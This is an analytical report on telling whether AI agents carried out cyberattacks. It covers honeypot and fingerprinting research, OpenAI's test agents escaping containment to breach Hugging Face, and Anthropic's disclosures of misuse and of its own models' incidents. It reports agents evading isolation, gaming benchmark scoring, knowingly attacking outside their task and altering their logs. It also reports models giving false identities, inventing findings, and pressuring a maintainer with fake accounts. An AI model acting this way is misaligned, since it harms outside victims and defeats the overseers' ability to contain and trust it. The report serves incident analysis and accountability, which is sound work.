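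These figures are now mostly of historical interest, and they probably undercounted agents even at the time. The decoys mainly attracted indiscriminate scanning of low-value targets, and an agent that ignored the instructions would have looked like any other bot.

Sysdig had a similar test in place on 29 May 2026, when another attacker broke into a marimo installation. Clark (2026) reports in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that an error message contained a planted direction to another address on the server, which the attacker then requested. Clark argues that a person would have skipped over the direction. This is better evidence than the signs from 10 May, because the defenders set the test beforehand and could predict how a person would respond.

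How much better depends on the wording of the message, which he doesn't give. If the message plainly contained a web address, a script that follows every link would have passed too. The attacker's software also repeated an instruction that was invisible on screen, but this only shows that some program was reading the raw data.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that honeypots produce almost no false alarms, because legitimate users have no reason to visit them. That reliability applies to detecting an attack, not to identifying the attacker as an AI agent, since most of a honeypot's visitors are ordinary bots and a test can mistake them for agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also warn that most methods for telling agents from people and bots haven't been experimentally validated against advanced agents that try to avoid detection. Attackers can imitate or hide any of these traces, so neither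 their presence nor their absence is conclusive.

Decoys also have to be in place before the attack, so the hospital's investigators could not use them to test an intruder who had already left.

### Identifying the model

Research on identifying the model behind an agent often assumes that an agent was involved. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, assumes the website's owner has already established that the visitor is automated.

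In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to do something similar for cyberattacks. They want to identify both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. The title comes from a biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced a word.

Their decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as login keys, but first require what look like routine administrative steps. One opens a session only after the visitor states which model it runs on. It then requires written records, such as a log entry and a note on how to undo a change, before it provides the keys. The researchers break this writing into sequences of two to five characters, count how often each occurs, and give more weight to the distinctive ones. They compare the result with samples from known models and choose the closest match.

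Harnesses differ more in how they handle data and delays than in what they write. Another decoy leaks passwords in three formats, because some harnesses mask certain formats before they reach the model. If an agent tries to log in with a partly masked password, the masking reveals which harness it uses. The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to test when the harness times out, and it records whether requests arrive together or one at a time.

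The researchers tested this in simulated attacks with 15 models and seven kinds of task, from finding weaknesses to stealing data.

| Inferred | Evidence used | Correct | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name the agent gave | 84–90% | 7% |
| Model | Writing style | 36–54% | 7% |
| Model | Both | 90–92% | 7% |
| Harness | Handling of passwords and delays | 92% | 25% |

The ranges cover different decoys, including trials with tasks or harnesses that the writing classifier was not trained on. Most of the accuracy in identifying models comes from agents giving their real name when a form has a field for it. In a separate trial, the researchers told six models to conceal their identity, and the accuracy of stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it uses any plausible stated name. Accuracy from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, although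 this trial was easier, with a single task and models whose writing the classifier was trained on. A revised rule that relied more on style raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%.

Even agents with no such instruction often gave false names. They did so at least once in 32% of the attacks, and 46% of the 16,925 names that the decoys received did not belong to the model that sent them. Thirteen of the 15 models called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model, at least once. One run of xAI's Grok 4.6 used 69 different spellings and names. To deal with this, *Say Shibboleth* discards common false answers and takes the first plausible name that remains. A victim who found "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in a log and blamed Anthropic could be accusing the wrong company, even if nobody had deliberately planted the name.

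The study also casts doubt on older decoys. Pasquini and colleagues compared their form with a planted instruction of the kind used in 2024. The form revealed the agent's true model name in 14 of 15 attacks, while the instruction revealed it in none of 30. In the attacks they could fairly compare, every agent that saw the instruction recognised it as attempted manipulation. Agents still responded to it 27 times, with blank, generic or false answers, so such a test may reveal that an agent is present even when it cannot identify the model.

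The study's main limitation for public attribution is that every attacker in it was an AI agent, so it doesn't measure how often the method would mistake a person or a conventional script for one. The writing test always picks the nearest known model, even if a person wrote the text. The researchers have recorded some real attacks in a small trial on the open internet, including one by a model and harness they had not planned for, but these are still too few to show how accurate the method is outside the laboratory.

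Victims without such decoys have much less evidence. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that Sysdig could not identify the model behind JadePuffer or see its instructions. Investigators found access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, but the agent had stolen them, so they were not evidence of which model it used.

### How often would a positive test be right?

If agents carry out few intrusions, even a good test for them can be wrong about most of the intrusions it flags. Suppose a security firm runs a test on 10,000 intrusions. The test detects 90% of those that agents carried out and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures and the base rates below are illustrative.

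If agents carried out 0.5% of 10,000 intrusions, the test flags 45 of those 50 cases. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,950, or 199 cases. Agents therefore carried out only 18% of the 244 flagged intrusions. If agents carried out 20% of the 10,000 intrusions, the same test flags 1,800 cases correctly and 160 wrongly, so agents carried out 92% of the flagged intrusions.

| Share of intrusions by agents | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged case is genuine |
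|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 2% | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |

In the top row, a test that caught every agent would raise the 18% only to 20%, while cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%. Researchers who want their tests to support public accusations should therefore try them on large numbers of human and scripted attacks, which *Say Shibboleth* did not do.

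The base rate is very uncertain. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers have "almost no empirical basis" for assessing how autonomous attacks are changing the threat. The 2024 honeypot recorded about one possible agent per million interactions, but most of those interactions were indiscriminate probes of a decoy, and agents' share of successful break-ins two years later could be very different. CISA's "numerous" cases suggest that agents are no longer so rare, but the agency gave no total for comparison. The rate will also vary by target. Sysdig has reported several AI-driven attacks on marimo installations, so an agent may be a more reasonable first guess there than at a hospital.

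If a security firm estimates the base rate by counting the cases it has flagged, it will count false alarms as attacks by agents. In the top row of the table, the firm would flag 244 of 10,000 intrusions and might report that agents carry out 2.4% of attacks, almost five times the true share. An analyst who used that figure as the base rate for the next flagged case would put the chance that an agent carried out the attack at 53% instead of 18%.

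## How was the Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI's agents?

Investigators who conclude from an attack's traces that an AI agent carried it out seldom learn whether they were right. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had reached this conclusion about an intrusion, and five days later OpenAI, which had been running the agents, confirmed it. Both companies later published long accounts, so readers can compare what each claimed at the time with what was learned later.

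Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion into its systems "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Its evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder had worked from many short-lived computers, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but these blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) on their own machines.

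Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model, whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

Hugging Face published none of the log that day, so outsiders had to trust its account. But it had better evidence than most victims get. According to the detailed timeline it released later in July, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs were on an outside computer that the agents were using as a base. Unit 42 was similarly lucky with the hacker whose agent published his home directory. According to *SEC536*, a course page from the security training company SANS, the 17,000 events included "agent monologues". A fixed script would not normally produce those, so they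 are much better evidence of an agent than speed is.

The log also contained test code that looked like malware. On 16 July, Hugging Face described separating real damage from "decoy activity", a term that suggests the attacker meant to mislead it. SANS instead describes agents that produce large amounts of false evidence unintentionally.

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But they could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

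OpenAI describes several chances to notice this in its technical report of 26 August. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July, and the next day responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it.

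OpenAI took the damaged service offline and blocked the weakness. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another message board and reached the internet again.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for handling the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Its responders had identified the board on 27 June, but that information had not reached the people deciding whether to resume testing. A developer's logs can contain evidence of an incident for weeks before anyone at the company understands it.

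The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents when it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It made this inquiry on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, though Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI's staff gave in August.

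### How the two investigations met

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. Nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. Responders found that the agents had been storing files in a user's account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

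Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also said its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

A shared incident was by far the best explanation for these matches, although each one has another possible explanation. Two intruders can steal the same credentials, and OpenAI claims only that the overlap made it "possible" that the companies were investigating one incident. Strangers could have used the Organization 1 account, because its login details were already public. The server's name might have meant that OpenAI was another victim, whose machine the attacker had used as a relay. But all three coincidences would have had to occur in the same few days, while OpenAI's own records showed its agents handling the stolen material.

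OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that "we now know" its models had driven the incident. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. One day is very little time for a public attribution, but most of the harm of a hasty accusation falls on whoever is wrongly accused, and OpenAI was accusing itself. It also labelled its findings preliminary, and several later changed.

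### The first statement, claim by claim

| Claim | Hugging Face on 16 July | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | An AI agent system ran the attack | Right |
| Autonomy | It did so "end to end" | Right about the attack; people had launched the agents and set their original tasks |
| Identity | Model unknown, perhaps a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one | Right to say "unknown"; both guesses were wrong |
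| Responsibility | Nobody named, but an "attacker" with offensive tools | Unknown at the time; the suggestion of a hostile attacker was wrong |
| Causation | The intruder's actions exposed internal datasets and credentials | Right, with the full extent still under assessment |

Both of Hugging Face's guesses about the model assumed that someone had obtained an AI system and removed its restrictions. Hugging Face left out the possibility that the developer itself was running the model without them. It then wrote that "either way" no usage policy had bound the attacker. That conclusion was too firm for an incomplete list of possibilities, but it was close to the truth because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its safeguards against hacking for the test.

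Dubach thinks the first notice had the correct level of certainty. That is fair for the part about exposed data, where Hugging Face reported what it had found and what it was still checking. Its guesses about the model were riskier, even though it also wrote "we do not know". Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Anyone who took the guess about an open-weight model as a finding on 16 July might have started looking for a foreign developer to blame.

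### What only OpenAI's records could settle

Hugging Face might never have identified the model from its own evidence. ExploitGym is a published test, so any laboratory or hobbyist running it could have left the traces of it in the log. Pasquini and colleagues' writing-style method would not have helped either, because nobody outside OpenAI had samples from the unreleased model that carried out most of the intrusion.

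Hugging Face's logs also could not show what people had asked the agents to do. An operator who wanted the company's data could have ordered the same intrusion. OpenAI's records linked the commands to particular test runs, and those runs to a model, its instructions and its written reasoning. They showed that the agents' original task was ExploitGym and that the agents themselves came up with the plan to attack Hugging Face.

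The attribution depends heavily on one company's records, so the outside review matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices, and the safety organisation Redwood Research sent one. They spent six days there over three visits and took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

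Mostly with AI assistance, they read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents communicated there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts given to the reviewers were incomplete at first. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. The reviewers then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over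 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of what agents did there.

Other limits remained:

- The review covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It left out the agents' behaviour in May, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded.
- The reviewers could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request data.
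- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The reviewers state that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.
- They were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this influenced their judgement in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

The reviewers also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One AI assistant overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers did not notice the assistants lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it. Their totals are best treated as estimates, although an error of a hundred agents either way would not change the conclusion about who was behind the attack.

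Agents had altered small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators also need to verify developer logs, most usefully against a record that the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face could compare the agents' logs with those of its own platform, and a second source turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that independent researchers reassembled from links the agents had left on a public website. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own evidence.

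Some of that code mentioned OpenAI's internal Artifactory, so an outsider could have found a clue to who ran the agents without OpenAI's help. But the researchers were searching two months after OpenAI admitted its involvement, when they already knew the dates and what an Artifactory address would mean. The links could corroborate that admission but could not show which model had written each piece of code or what instructions it had received.

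### What the companies had to correct

| Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|
| 21 July, OpenAI: the second model was "pre-release" | 28 July, OpenAI: it was a research prototype never intended for release |
| 21 July, OpenAI: its security team discovered the activity internally | 26 August, OpenAI: the team's alert concerned separate activity on OpenAI's systems, and contact with Hugging Face revealed the connection |
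| July, both companies: the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions | 26 August, Wijk and colleagues: they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| 29 July, Fortune (2026): Modal, a cloud company, said the agents had accessed its systems | 26 August, OpenAI: they had taken over one customer's application, and Modal's platform was not compromised |
| 26 August, OpenAI: on 13 May an agent used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file | 16 September, independent researchers: agents used two accounts and also probed Hugging Face's servers |

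*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of finding one another. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject a flag obtained by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test never made that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The companies had first given a different motive, which was a reasonable guess because the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

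OpenAI has not fully settled on one explanation. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions online a "primary driver" of the incident, but later describes agents that kept attacking for days after they had the correct flag. The reviewers' account fits that behaviour better. It is based on what the agents wrote as they worked, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from what they took.

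The September correction came from an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Claims Journal, reports his finding that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Two outside experts agreed with the attribution because the behaviour matched what they knew of the agents. That is weaker evidence than the matches of 20 July, but OpenAI did not dispute it. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity.

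Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the May probing led to a breach or formed part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing could have prevented the later intrusion. That is possible, but another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the tests continued even though OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

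Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that OpenAI's employees learned of its agents' part in another incident, at the software library RubyGems, only after an outside group had found it. If that is right, a developer's failure to report an incident is weak evidence that its models weren't involved.

Press coverage introduced some errors. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that one of "two autonomous OpenAI agents" spent about two and a half days in the company's systems before carrying out more than 17,600 hacking actions. This makes it look as if Hugging Face had overlooked a waiting intruder for days. The original sentence, reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives two and a half days as the length of the intrusion itself. There were also two models, not two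 agents, and the 17,600 actions cover the whole campaign from 9 to 13 July, including preparations elsewhere. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of them (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's production systems.

### Rogue AI or human failure?

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a television station's headline in which OpenAI "says its AI technology acted on its own". OpenAI's announcement of 21 July does not contain that phrase. It describes models the company was testing with reduced safeguards, and the headline omits the company's role.

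People who call this a case of rogue AI have good evidence. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness in the target software, and nobody told them to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of the 533 already active on the message board joined in. A few refused, which suggests the situation alone did not force the others. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the incident as the first publicly known attack that an autonomous agent system designed and carried out, and complains that few people seem ready to face the implications.

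The case for human failure draws largely on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI gave agents tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, agents given ChatGPT's normal instructions and software were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Dubach also finds explanations weak when they blame only the model.

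These positions conflict less than they seem, since one is mainly about autonomy and the other about responsibility. OpenAI's statement that "no human directed" the agents' actions can be true without excusing the company. The two causes are also compatible. Agents that respected the limits of their task would not have exploited the weak containment, and working monitors might have stopped agents that ignored those limits. The agents' disposition to cheat can also be traced to people, because OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it.

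The parties still disagree about how much blame OpenAI deserves. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged it under the US computer-crime law and compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately released his program, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", but also noted that the offence requires someone to hack knowingly and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

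Negligence is a more plausible charge than intent. The strongest evidence for it is that OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July after the agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI's responsibility depends more on what the staff involved knew on those dates than on anything in the agents' transcripts, but the METR and Redwood review did not cover what the staff knew.

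## How far can a company's account of its own AI be trusted?

AI developers often have the best evidence of what happened in an incident, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case, but they also stand to gain or lose from what the public concludes.

AI companies have incentives to give both dramatic and modest accounts of incidents. A dramatic account advertises the model's capabilities and the staff's skill at catching criminals, and it can support a policy the company favours. A modest account limits liability and reassures customers. Companies are probably most tempted to be dramatic when an outsider has misused the model, because they can then take credit for the investigation, whereas they may be blamed when their own tests or products go wrong. Even when reporting misuse, though, a company has to admit that its model's safeguards failed.

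### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and says that a "handful" of the intrusions succeeded. It says that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in the Chinese connection.

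The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, gave the tasks to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. A person chose the targets and gave approval before Claude broke in, before it used stolen passwords to go further, and before it took data.

News reports changed some of Anthropic's claims. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed that the group targeted that many and breached only a few. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* describes the group as "highly likely" to have Chinese government funding, which turns Anthropic's statement about confidence into one about likelihood.

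### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

Anthropic never defines the unit behind its best-known number, the AI's share of "tactical work", which could be measured in commands, requests or hours. It also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", as if tactical work and total effort were the same. But total effort should include building the software that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part and that people did it.

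Two worked examples in the report give the time spent by Claude and by a person. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours on a database, and the person spends 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share in these examples would be between 86% and 99% if measured in hours, but close to zero if measured by the decisions to break in or to take data, because a person made them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Anthropic's own estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

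The hackers were approvers on the scale that grades autonomy by the user's role, which fits Klein's description. He said that Claude listed a target's systems, then waited for a person to review the list before continuing, and he called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The report's summary makes the operation sound more autonomous by calling it a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

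The main evidence for the percentage is speed. At its peak, the activity included thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic could see that the requests went to Claude, and nobody can approve several actions a second, so the speed is good evidence that Claude worked unsupervised between approvals. It is weak evidence of Claude's share of the whole campaign, because it covers only the peaks, which could have been short. At two requests a second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes.

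Anthropic also argues that Claude must have been analysing stolen data by itself, because it received far more data than it produced. But the same pattern would appear if a person had asked Claude for short summaries of long files.

Anthropic's report says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work. This is an awkward admission for a company selling a capable model, which makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable. But it also means that Claude's own statements in the logs are unreliable evidence of what the hackers stole. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how, and its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data.

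### What the objections reach

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described only familiar techniques. Another specialist, who writes as djnn, pointed out that it gave no internet domains, file hashes or tool names, so defenders could not search their networks for the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had to intervene and where the model had failed.

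These objections bear on different claims.

| Claim | Evidence Anthropic published | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | Its own statement that the hackers used Claude, without log excerpts | Outsiders can't verify it, though the critics give little reason to doubt it |
| Autonomy | Peak request rates and two timed examples | People built the software and approved the important steps |
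| Identity | The name of the model, and a new label for the group | No technical traces connect the label to any known group |
| Responsibility | None in the report; some reasons in a later interview | A Chinese state group would have little reason to use an American model |
| Causation | A "handful" of breaches, with no victims named | Without indicators, nobody else can look for the damage |

The missing indicators therefore matter most for identity, responsibility and causation, and would have done little to settle the argument about autonomy. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques concerns how new or dangerous the attack was, which is not one of the five claims. Ars Technica's question about what use the autonomy was if so few attacks succeeded concerns the same issue.

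Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives instead. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published open models, so he had an interest too. The report doesn't propose such rules, but it ends by arguing that Claude's abilities make it "crucial for cyber defense", which is close to a sales pitch. Such a motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't prove that any of the five claims is false.

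Anthropic replied that it had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Klein said the company did not want to share them with the general public. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding victims' names and details of their systems, but a much weaker one for withholding the attackers' server addresses, which need not identify any victim.

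A better reply is that the evidence for autonomy sits in account logs, and publishing those could expose victims and show other criminals how to get past Claude's safeguards. The usual evidence would also be a poor substitute. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported with "a high degree of confidence" that a suspected Chinese group was using language models, and published indicators. According to The Stack, it based this on nonsensical decisions, the pace of the campaign and the variety of attacks, and warned that no single piece of evidence could be conclusive. Volexity could show outsiders the intrusions, but it had to infer the use of AI. Anthropic could observe that use directly but showed outsiders almost nothing. Still, Anthropic could have published a few redacted exchanges, or at least explained how it arrived at its percentage.

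Later events also count in Anthropic's favour. In 2025, Dan Tentler, a security consultant, refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else. That general doubt is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face intrusion and Google's discovery of an attack that AI ran from end to end. Those cases involved later systems, however. They make it more plausible that Claude did most of the work in September 2025, but they don't confirm any particular percentage.

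They don't help establish the Chinese connection. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and that there was further evidence he could not reveal. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and were apparently inactive on a Chinese holiday, but working hours are easy to fake. The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but an outsider can't tell without the addresses.

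Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose Claude, a closely monitored American model, over a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but if secrecy and exposure both count as evidence against Beijing, neither helps much in testing whether Beijing was responsible. A simpler explanation is that the hackers thought Claude was the best tool available and didn't expect to be caught.

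### More to check in 2026

Anthropic's next large misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), gave outsiders much more information to work with. It describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, names the malware, gives one operator's online handle, "JackPoterz", and includes a section for indicators of compromise. It also notes that Microsoft had published its own report in July on a method these hackers used, redirecting hotel guests' wireless traffic and infecting their devices, so investigators can compare the two accounts. For a French-speaking criminal, the report lists three aliases and the web domain of a shop for stolen card data that posed as a French police site.

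The wording on who was responsible is also more careful. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the Russian operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. Readers can look up that reporting. But "consistent with" is a weak standard, and the phrase doesn't indicate how likely the attribution is or how confident Anthropic is in it.

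Readers still have to take the company's word on how autonomously the AI acted. In one case, criminals copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. Anthropic writes that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work", again without saying what unit it used to measure the work. The report also states that none of the misuse involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. That result is flattering to Anthropic, and only Anthropic could check it. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

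The same report refers in passing to the 2025 operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", without mentioning China. This may just be loose wording. If Anthropic has become less sure, it should explain why, because others have been repeating the original accusation for a year.

### Admissions against interest

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, since people seldom invent them. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was such a statement, and it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. The prompts had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and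 ran. The two victims that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet.

That is a good reason to believe that the break-ins happened and that Claude carried them out, but a weaker reason to accept the company's explanation, which can still protect its interests. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model. The facts it reported allow a harsher reading. In all four test runs that hit one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

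An admission can also be incomplete. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs, using AI to do much of the reading. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found only while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The set contained a fourth break-in from January, whereas the company had previously dated the earliest to April. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

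Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides a more direct comparison. It ran a hacking test 43 times with internet access deliberately turned on. In nine of those runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported the incident in August and published an analysis of the model's behaviour on 23 October. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day.

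The two analyses agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have realised that they were being tested. The first explanation is much better news for a company that sells the newer models. Readers who saw only one analysis might not have learned that the question was open.

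### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic made a further set of admissions on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
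- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic identified itself as the source of a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Philadelphia Police Department said the tip had reached its website on 18 July. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the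 model wrote that it remembered "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page it was reading gave no description of the killer.

This attribution is unusually secure because two organisations had separate records of the same event. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. These records support Anthropic's claim that the harm was small. They also show that a spam label on someone else's website, rather than anything at Anthropic, kept the tip from investigators.

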